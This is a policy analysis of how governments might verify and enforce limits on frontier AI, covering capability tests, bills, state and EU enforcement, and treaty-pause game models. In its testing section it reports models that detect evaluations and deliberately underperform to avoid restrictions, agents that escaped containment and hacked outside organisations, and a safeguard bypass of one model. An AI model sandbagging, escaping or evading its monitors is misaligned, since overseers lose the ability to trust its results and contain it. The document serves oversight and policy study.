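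Regulators could also limit speed by requiring waiting periods instead of measuring capability. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A 90-day wait would still allow about four generations a year. If each added five points, progress would be 20 points a year, which is faster than the recent trend. The wait would therefore prevent weekly leaps but might not slow current progress at all. Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which the only models companies could use for AI research would be those that finished training at least nine months earlier. At 14 points a year, those models would be about ten points behind the newest. An auditor can check either rule from training records and access logs, without running capability tests.

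### What a low score doesn't prove

To show that a company is obeying a capability ceiling, an auditor has to establish that its model lacks an ability. Tests are bad at this for several reasons.

A model may fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough to make it succeed. If it fails a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Someone who let it try 1,000 times might get 30 successes. A better prompt or better tools might raise the rate further. Failure is also weak evidence about what the next version can do. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when, after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, they began to answer long-standing questions one after another.

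Models can also detect when they are being tested. In 2025 researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Pachocki expects newer models to get better at this, which would make it harder to infer from a test how they ordinarily behave.

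A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model read that it might not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test, and then deliberately gave some wrong answers. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as capabilities research, but only 10 per cent in matched tasks framed as safety research. The company's monitors mostly missed this. An auditor who had used only the safety-framed tasks would have underestimated the model by more than a third.

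Even an accurate score can go out of date without anyone training a new model from scratch. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised its V3 base model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent. GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4 on perplexity, which suggests that OpenAI also got most of its progress between 2023 and late 2025 from later training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and no auditor will test the result.

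Finally, a model has to exist before anyone can test it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it had already built the model. By the time a company discovers that its model exceeds a ceiling, spies can steal the model and the company's own staff can use it. The test itself may also be dangerous, as OpenAI's July breakout showed. Regulators can accept testing after a product is built for most products, because they can recall faulty ones, such as cars, but a ban on superintelligence assumes that the first breach might be irreversible.

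### Margins, forecasts and suspicious gains

Governments could allow for these errors by setting the legal ceiling well below the level they fear. Suppose danger begins at 200 points, later training could add ten, and the test could be off by two. The ceiling should then be no higher than 188. Companies would resist this 12-point margin because it equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Nobody knows, however, where danger begins or how much later training can add. A margin also doesn't help much against a model that deliberately hides much of its ability.

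Forecasts help because no one can test a model before it exists. A model's prediction error falls fairly regularly as developers use more compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A regulator could require a forecast before each large run, test the partly trained model at intervals, and stop the run as it approached the ceiling. But a forecast of prediction error doesn't show which abilities a model will have, and Pachocki concedes that OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The forecast would also miss most of what reinforcement learning adds.

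Lifland and colleagues would adjust limits on inputs according to measured capability. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. If capabilities still rose too fast, the government could raise those minimums. If a capability score was wrong, the government might set the minimums badly, but it could correct them later, and auditors could still enforce them using the companies' records.

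Test scores can also help inspectors decide where to look. Scher includes tests for unexplained capability gains among the possible checks on a research ban. Suppose a company declares how much compute and which known methods it used, and inspectors expect a score of about 172 from that. If the model scores 180, the company may have used undeclared chips, copied a competitor's model or discovered a forbidden method. The score wouldn't prove a breach, because the company may also have been lucky with its data, but it would justify an inspection. A false alarm would take up only some of the company's time. Models that underperform would escape this check too.

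This use of scores could work to some extent even between rival states. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models or pay to use commercial ones, and Chinese testers can do the same with many American models, so neither government has to consent to an inspection. These tests can show that a rival has passed a ceiling, but low scores can't prove that it has stayed below one, because a state that knew its models were being tested could keep its best model secret.

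### The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the US government limit the pace of AI development. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it is the first bill to address pacing directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies developing frontier models to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

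The clause names no scale, no rate and no event that would trigger a limit. Its wording might even let the companies write their own bounds, with CAISI deciding only that they must have some. Leaving the number out of the statute is sensible, because a benchmark that Congress chose in 2027 might be useless by 2028. But a company could challenge a limit in court as arbitrary, and CAISI would need a public reason for choosing, say, seven points a year over ten. The words "or on inputs" may be the most useful part of the clause, because they let CAISI limit compute if it cannot defend a measurement of capability.

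Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. At the recent rate, the best score on the Epoch index would rise from 174 to 195 in that time, nearly as large an increase as that from GPT-5 to today's best models. Emergency orders could cover those 18 months only if the government already had tests good enough to tell when an order was needed.

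### Superintelligence as a legal line

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, needs a definition of superintelligence that a criminal court can apply. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, an AI system meets the Act's definition if it is better than people at mental work in most fields, or if it could wipe out humanity or take away its power.

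The comparison with people is unclear about which people and which fields. If a model beat the average adult in 90 of 100 fields but the best specialist in only 30, it would be superintelligent on one reading and not on the other. Today's models might already meet the looser standard if the fields were mostly written examinations. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and since AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, that could include ordinary coding assistants.

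The part about destroying humanity has a different weakness, which is that no one can safely test whether an AI could do it. Prosecutors would have to rely on smaller experiments and expert opinion, and the defence would have experts too. The bill punishes people who breach some provisions recklessly, which normally means they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The best evidence of that would be a company's own forecasts and test results, so companies would have a reason not to test unless the law also required it.

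Other definitions are no easier to apply. Andrea Miotti's essay in Persuasion describes superintelligent AIs as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions. He wasn't drafting a law, but if a law required all three traits, a developer could avoid the law by keeping one person in the process. Casar's slogan, AI "too powerful for humans to control", depends on the controllers as well as the model, so the same model could be legal in a well-guarded laboratory and illegal in a careless one.

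*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) by defining it as whatever could cause human extinction. Courts could not enforce such a ban in time, because the offence would depend on the outcome. Vague wording would also let companies stay just within the law, as multinationals do with tax. The essay recommends banning specific precursors, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or to deceive systematically, and making companies liable whatever they intended. It compares these precursors to the 8-kilogram plutonium threshold in nuclear safeguards.

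That is a better way to draft a ban, but limits on a model's abilities are harder to verify than limits on plutonium. Plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected, whereas a model may perform differently when it detects that it is being tested. The law would also have to define "systematic deception" as carefully as "superintelligence". A legislature could instead let an agency publish a list of tests and the maximum score a model may get on each. A court could apply that list without deciding what intelligence is, but a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test would remain legal.

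Until someone writes such a list, prosecutors would find the bill's temporary pause much easier to use than its permanent ban. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, counting both integer and floating-point arithmetic so that developers cannot avoid it by changing the number format. The new department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. This compute threshold is therefore the most enforceable part of the bill to ban superintelligence, but it would weaken between adjustments as algorithms improved.

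## Approval before release, audits and reporting duties

A government can require developers to get approval before releasing a model, admit auditors and report accidents, even if it has not decided how capable a model may be. Governments already enforce similar duties on banks and drug companies. An unlicensed release is easy to detect and stop, but companies' internal use of their models is much harder to detect. In 2026, regulators mostly learned about internal use from the companies themselves or from their victims.

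### Seven rules and the evidence of a breach

| Rule | What counts as a breach | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Offering a model to customers without approval | The product, which officials can try for themselves |
| Ban on publishing weights | Posting the parameters for download | The file and its copies |
| Independent audits | Skipping an audit or withholding records | A missing report, or records that don't match |
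| Inspectors inside the company | Refusing them access | The inspectors' own testimony |
| Incident reports | Staying silent or reporting late | Logs, victims and staff |
| Published safety plans | Publishing no plan, or not following it | A missing document, or test records that contradict the plan |
| Whistleblower protection | Punishing an employee for a report | The employee, emails and personnel files |

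Duties to publish something are the easiest to check because anyone can see whether a document exists. Checking whether a company follows its safety plan requires access to its test records. Whistleblower protection has the unusual advantage that every breach has a victim who knows about it and has a reason to complain.

A company can't sell a model in secret. An official can buy access, send the model questions and save the answers as evidence. The law must specify whether a preview for a few chosen partners counts as a release, but the partners at least know they have the model.

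Internal deployment produces no such evidence, because the model runs on the same chips as the company's other work and only staff use it. The start of deployment is also unclear, since researchers try out half-trained versions every day. A law could say that deployment starts when an agent running on the model gets permission to change the company's code, or when more than, say, 50 employees can use the model. An inspector with a staff login could check both. Common Dreams reports that in November Dario Amodei proposed evaluators with such "employee-like access", and risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

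### Published weights can't be recalled

A ban on publishing weights is easy to monitor for the same reason a licence is, because officials can find any file that the public can find. But detection comes too late. Even if officials got the file taken down after a day, anyone who had already downloaded it could post it again. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on the open internet.

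The Llama leak also shows that it may be impossible to tell from a leaked file who posted it. A developer could give each recipient a slightly different copy to make leaks traceable, but this would not identify a thief who stole the original. A ban therefore works mainly by threatening to punish a known company that publishes on purpose. That threat is credible against Meta or Mistral in their home countries. An American ban would not reach a Chinese developer, and Americans could still download its models.

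Existing rules and proposals have mostly avoided the problem of published model weights. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of some models' weights but exempted weights that developers had already published. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government could enforce that fairly easily because it owns the devices, but everyone else could still use the models. A licensing law would do more if it treated publishing weights as a release, because officials would then examine the model while only its developer had it.

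### The state laws and their fines

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety and says the governor vetoed a stricter predecessor in 2024. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, O'Melveny.

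New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 too, and from 2028 large developers there will need an independent audit every year. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

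These fines are very small relative to the largest companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. That is about $185 million a day. If skipping a required safety step let it release a model a month early and raised that month's revenue by 1 per cent, it would gain about $57 million. The state would have to prove 57 separate violations, at $1 million each, to recover that amount. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a federal draft from June proposed fines of up to $1 million per day. The maximum would be about half a per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue.

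The reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to notice its breach of the Australian health portal. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. If it had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 14 August and California's 15-day deadline on 26 August. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would have required a report by 18 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September.

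The breach also probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state definitions of that term with the June draft's. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. An agent that reads private files without injuring anyone could fall outside the state definitions. Moran's bill is broader and would cover attempts to evade human oversight and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones.

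### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

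Bonta had good reasons to use them. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state can also ask for more than a fine. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

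The fines in the case could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines total $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, mostly by counting each misleading communication about a medical implant as a separate violation.

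The case also shows how slowly a state gets evidence from an unwilling company. Bonta opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September, whereas a resident inspector would have had the logs in July. According to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on these claims.

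### The EU's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents about general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue, compared with about $1 million for one violation in California.

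The Commission has not yet fined anyone over the summer's incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission sent both companies two requests for information each and received their answers on 24 November. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude broke into three organisations during security tests, after Anthropic's testing partner mistakenly left it with real internet access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

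Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research done before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company with careless containment breaks no rule until a model escapes and affects that market. The Commission's stronger argument is that Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale. If the courts accept that, the Commission could act on a bad risk assessment before anyone is hacked.

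### Nineteen days in June

The US government moved much faster in June, when it used export controls to cut off access to two models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June it received a government order barring every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

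Anthropic cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, after a 19-day suspension.

The government issued the order because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government had not published the order or its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared,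 so the public has mostly Anthropic's account of how serious the problem was.

The order's legal basis was shaky. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters usually concern chip sales to particular customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order rested partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a worldwide ban. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. One customer, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order struck down. Representative Ted Lieu, who wants a law requiring companies to be able to shut their models down, said the department had to "awkwardly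 use an export law", according to his office.

Anthropic obeyed at once anyway, while saying that it disagreed. A company with government contracts, investors and thousands of staff in the country has a lot to lose from defying an order, even one it might overturn in court. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month merely because the government asked.

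A government can therefore stop public access to a model within hours if the developer runs it on its own servers. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter would have achieved very little. The order also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models inside the company, including to help build the next ones.

### What three bills would let the government see and stop

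Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues compare the three most serious bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place:

| Bill | Who examines the models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan revised it in November | Independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Models it finds dangerous |
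| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, who test models before internal or public deployment | Models that fail its standards, and development itself in an emergency |

The bills differ most when the regulator is slow or unsure. Delay hurts the company under MONITOR, which keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, but helps the company under FRONTIER, which allows release unless the government steps in. The July version of FRONTIER let the Commerce Secretary suspend development only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defined a catastrophe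 as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision added a category for risks from recursive self-improvement.

SAFE would let the government see the most, because its evaluators would test models before the company's own staff could use them widely. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors' outline includes civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It also includes developer liability for harm that models do to third parties, which could matter more than the penalties because damages, unlike a fixed fine, grow with the harm.

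A fourth bill, Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it makes the rule's strength depend on the agency's staffing. If a dozen developers each submitted six models a year, and each review took ten people 30 days, the agency would have about six reviews under way at any time and would need 60 evaluators. With only 30 evaluators, it would miss the deadline on many models unless it did quicker, shallower reviews.

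None of these bills will be easy to enact. From January, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), both short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. In his June order on AI security, Trump asked developers to submit models voluntarily and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

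California may act first. In November its governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed emergency shutdown orders, ongoing oversight by independent evaluators, and a limit on the computing power a company may devote to AI research done by AI. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls these measures much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

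### Is legal power enough?

Domestic rules need far less new technology than a treaty, because a regulator can demand logs and question engineers instead of relying on tamper-proof chips. Licences, audit duties and whistleblower laws need no new technology.

But legal power was not enough in June, when the government wanted to exclude foreigners. Anthropic had no tool for telling which users were foreign, so hundreds of millions of people lost access. A regulator also can't use legal power to obtain records a company never kept, or to learn from the company about something it missed. Developers therefore need monitoring software that works, and OpenAI's had gaps.

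The larger problem is deciding whether a model is safe to release. A licensing law lets officials refuse a release but doesn't give them a way to judge when they should. Tests can miss abilities, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Regulators could refuse a licence whenever the evidence was inconclusive, which wouldn't require better tests but would block many harmless models. So a state can enforce the duty to ask permission with today's tools, but it can't judge safety more reliably than the tests allow.

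### Who writes the standards, and who checks them

The laws in force mostly hold companies to plans that they write themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make vague ones. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods.

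The government could write the standards itself, as it would under SAFE. Its standards may be worse at first, since companies know their models best, and could go out of date quickly. A simpler fix would be to let a regulator reject plans that are too vague to test. If California had been able to do that, OpenAI would have had to settle what its framework meant before it released the model.

Expertise is scarce in both government and the private sector. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that the market for private assessors under the July FRONTIER Act would take years to set up. Yet the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. With so few auditors available, some will probably be inexperienced or close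 to the company they examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. This argument is persuasive if the government can pay enough to hire assessors.

Relying on companies brings a risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. After the June order, Anthropic offered the government staff, computing power and evaluation tools. This help is useful, but an agency that depends on it may hesitate to block the company's next model. Companies also try to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.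 Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. A state could reduce the risk of capture by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself, so that no company chose or paid its own.

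The last objection is that companies, or their customers, will go elsewhere. Wiblin replies that a developer could not move all its researchers out of California within months, and that the state's laws can cover companies that do business there, within limits. Such laws work well for releases, because few developers would give up Californian customers, but less well for research. A company could move its internal models to a data centre in Texas and dispute California's right to inspect them, which is a good reason to prefer a federal law.

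Customers can leave much more easily. Five Democratic senators complained in August that sudden, unexplained limits on American models push buyers towards Chinese ones with open weights, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted Congress to set up a predictable process rather than give up on restrictions. Predictability would help a bank that needs to know whether its software will work next month, but not if American reviews kept the best models off the market for long periods while comparable Chinese models remained free to download.

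## Responding to a breach by another state

If China or the United States broke an AI treaty, the other country would have to respond by itself, since no court could stop the work. The threat of a response deters cheating only if the potential violator believes it and the response would take effect in time. The most believable response is usually to resume the forbidden work, which removes the violator's advantage but doesn't stop its project.

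### Five possible responses

| Response | Would the violator believe the threat? | How quickly would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the breach, for instance by restarting a paused training run | Usually, because it needs nobody's consent and recovers lost ground | Days or weeks, if chips and staff are ready |
| Cut off chips and cloud access | Yes, if the violator still depends on them | At once for rented chips, but chips already delivered keep working |
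| Trade sanctions | Partly, because they hurt both sides | Months or years |
| Sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a data centre | Often, because states have done it before and can deny it | Days, if spies have prepared it |
| Military force | Rarely, against a nuclear-armed state | Hours, with a risk of war |

The United States has already used up much of the second response. It tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two leaders met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That leaves fewer chip sales it could threaten to stop. A deal that allowed some sales would restore that threat, but would also give China more chips to use in a breach.

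China's best economic threat is to withhold rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. It restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The two countries have since kept extending a trade truce. Neither seems eager to resume the trade dispute, so either might leave a small or doubtful breach unanswered.

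Sabotage has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of those countries could have retaliated on the scale that China or the United States could.

### How much warning each breach gives

Take the illustrative treaty used earlier, which bans training runs above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

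| Breach | First evidence | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A state seizes 100,000 H100s from a monitored site and starts a forbidden run | It expels the inspectors, or the cameras go dark | About two weeks |
| It does the same run in secret on 10,000 hidden H100s | Satellite images or an informant, if anything | Five months at most, or ten weeks if someone finds the site halfway through |
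| It develops a forbidden training algorithm | A defector, or a model that is better than it should be | Often none |

A state could not hide a seizure of monitored chips, but two weeks is too short for sanctions to work. If the chips were spread out so that the state could seize only 10,000 before the other side reacted, the training run would take five months.

Hidden chips are slower but may never be found. Scher and colleagues note that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. One per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents counted earlier could finish the forbidden run in a week. If the world's stock doubled and one per cent were still hidden, the run would take half as long.

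A secret algorithm gives the least warning. It also shortens the warning from other breaches, because it reduces the compute a run needs. But gaining a decisive advantage may take much longer than finishing one forbidden run.

### Gan's model of a pause

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two rivals would keep to a pause if each could restart after catching the other cheating. The base case works like this:

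1. One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research.
2. The follower secretly resumes. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.
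3. Those 12 months, less any time the leader needs to restart, are the response window.
4. Monitors have some chance of discovering the cheating each month. Both countries can raise that chance by paying for more monitoring.
5. If the monitors discover it in time, the leader restarts and the two countries race.

Gan values keeping the pause at 2.5 for each country before monitoring costs, and racing at 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. A country tempted to cheat therefore complies if its chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 per cent, because at 32 per cent the expected value of cheating is also about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2).

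Monitoring also has to be affordable. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that to monitor the pause. Both countries can keep to the agreement when

ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w ≤ (C − R) / η

where T is the value of cheating successfully, C of keeping the pause and R of racing, w is the response window in months, and η is the cost of a unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most the countries will pay for. With a 12-month window these are 0.032 and 0.056, so the pause holds. With a window shorter than 6.9 months it doesn't.

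The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. After a year of honest compliance, a follower that starts to cheat can do its own research at twice the speed it could have at the beginning. Its catch-up time is then 8.6 months, and after two years it is 5.7, even though its best model is still just as far behind. The window falls below 6.9 months in month 19:

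| Case | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Both also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
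| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The pause never starts |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The model stops applying at the figure for cheaper monitoring, because by then the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating state could catch up. Gan compares these dates with Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

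A treaty could change compute growth more directly than the model's other assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that compute doubles every nine months, which is slower than Gan's estimate and would lengthen the pause. If the treaty also stopped the production of AI chips, the window in this model would stop shrinking. Cutting off the follower's chips after a breach would do less. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the 12 it needs to catch up. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, so protecting the leader's research may gain more time than restricting hardware.

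Other assumptions are more doubtful. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control on which the payoffs are based. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower therefore gains nothing from that breach if the goal is to finish first.

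In the model, monitors never raise false alarms and inspections reveal no military secrets. Even under these assumptions, the cheapest monitoring that deters a calculating government would miss 68 per cent of secret advances until it was too late. Few defence ministries would accept those odds, and requiring a higher chance of detection would make the agreement more expensive and shorter-lived.

### When restarting is a poor threat

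The model also depends on the leader wanting to restart. Its payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but in Gan's simulation of the same scenario, the chance is 80 per cent if both countries race from the start. At that level of danger, the leader would rather let the follower win than race, so the follower has no reason to fear a restart. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

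The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reaches a similar problem with a simpler game. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it, and causes expected damage of *r* to both. The payoffs depend on whether a second project adds to the danger:

| Who starts | Your payoff if the risks add up | Your payoff if two projects are no riskier than one |
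|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only you | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only the other party | −*r* | −*r* |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the risks add up. If *r* is 0.25, both parties start and both gain. If *r* is 0.75, each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both end up with −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs penalties. If *r* is 1.5, starting harms even the party that does it, so neither would start and no penalty is needed.

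If two projects are no riskier than one and *r* is 1.5, each party wants to hold off as long as the other does. Once one has started, joining reduces the other's loss from 1.5 to 0.5. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one insists on lighting candles, the other may as well light some too. Here a treaty mostly has to assure each side that the other hasn't started, so verification matters more than punishment.

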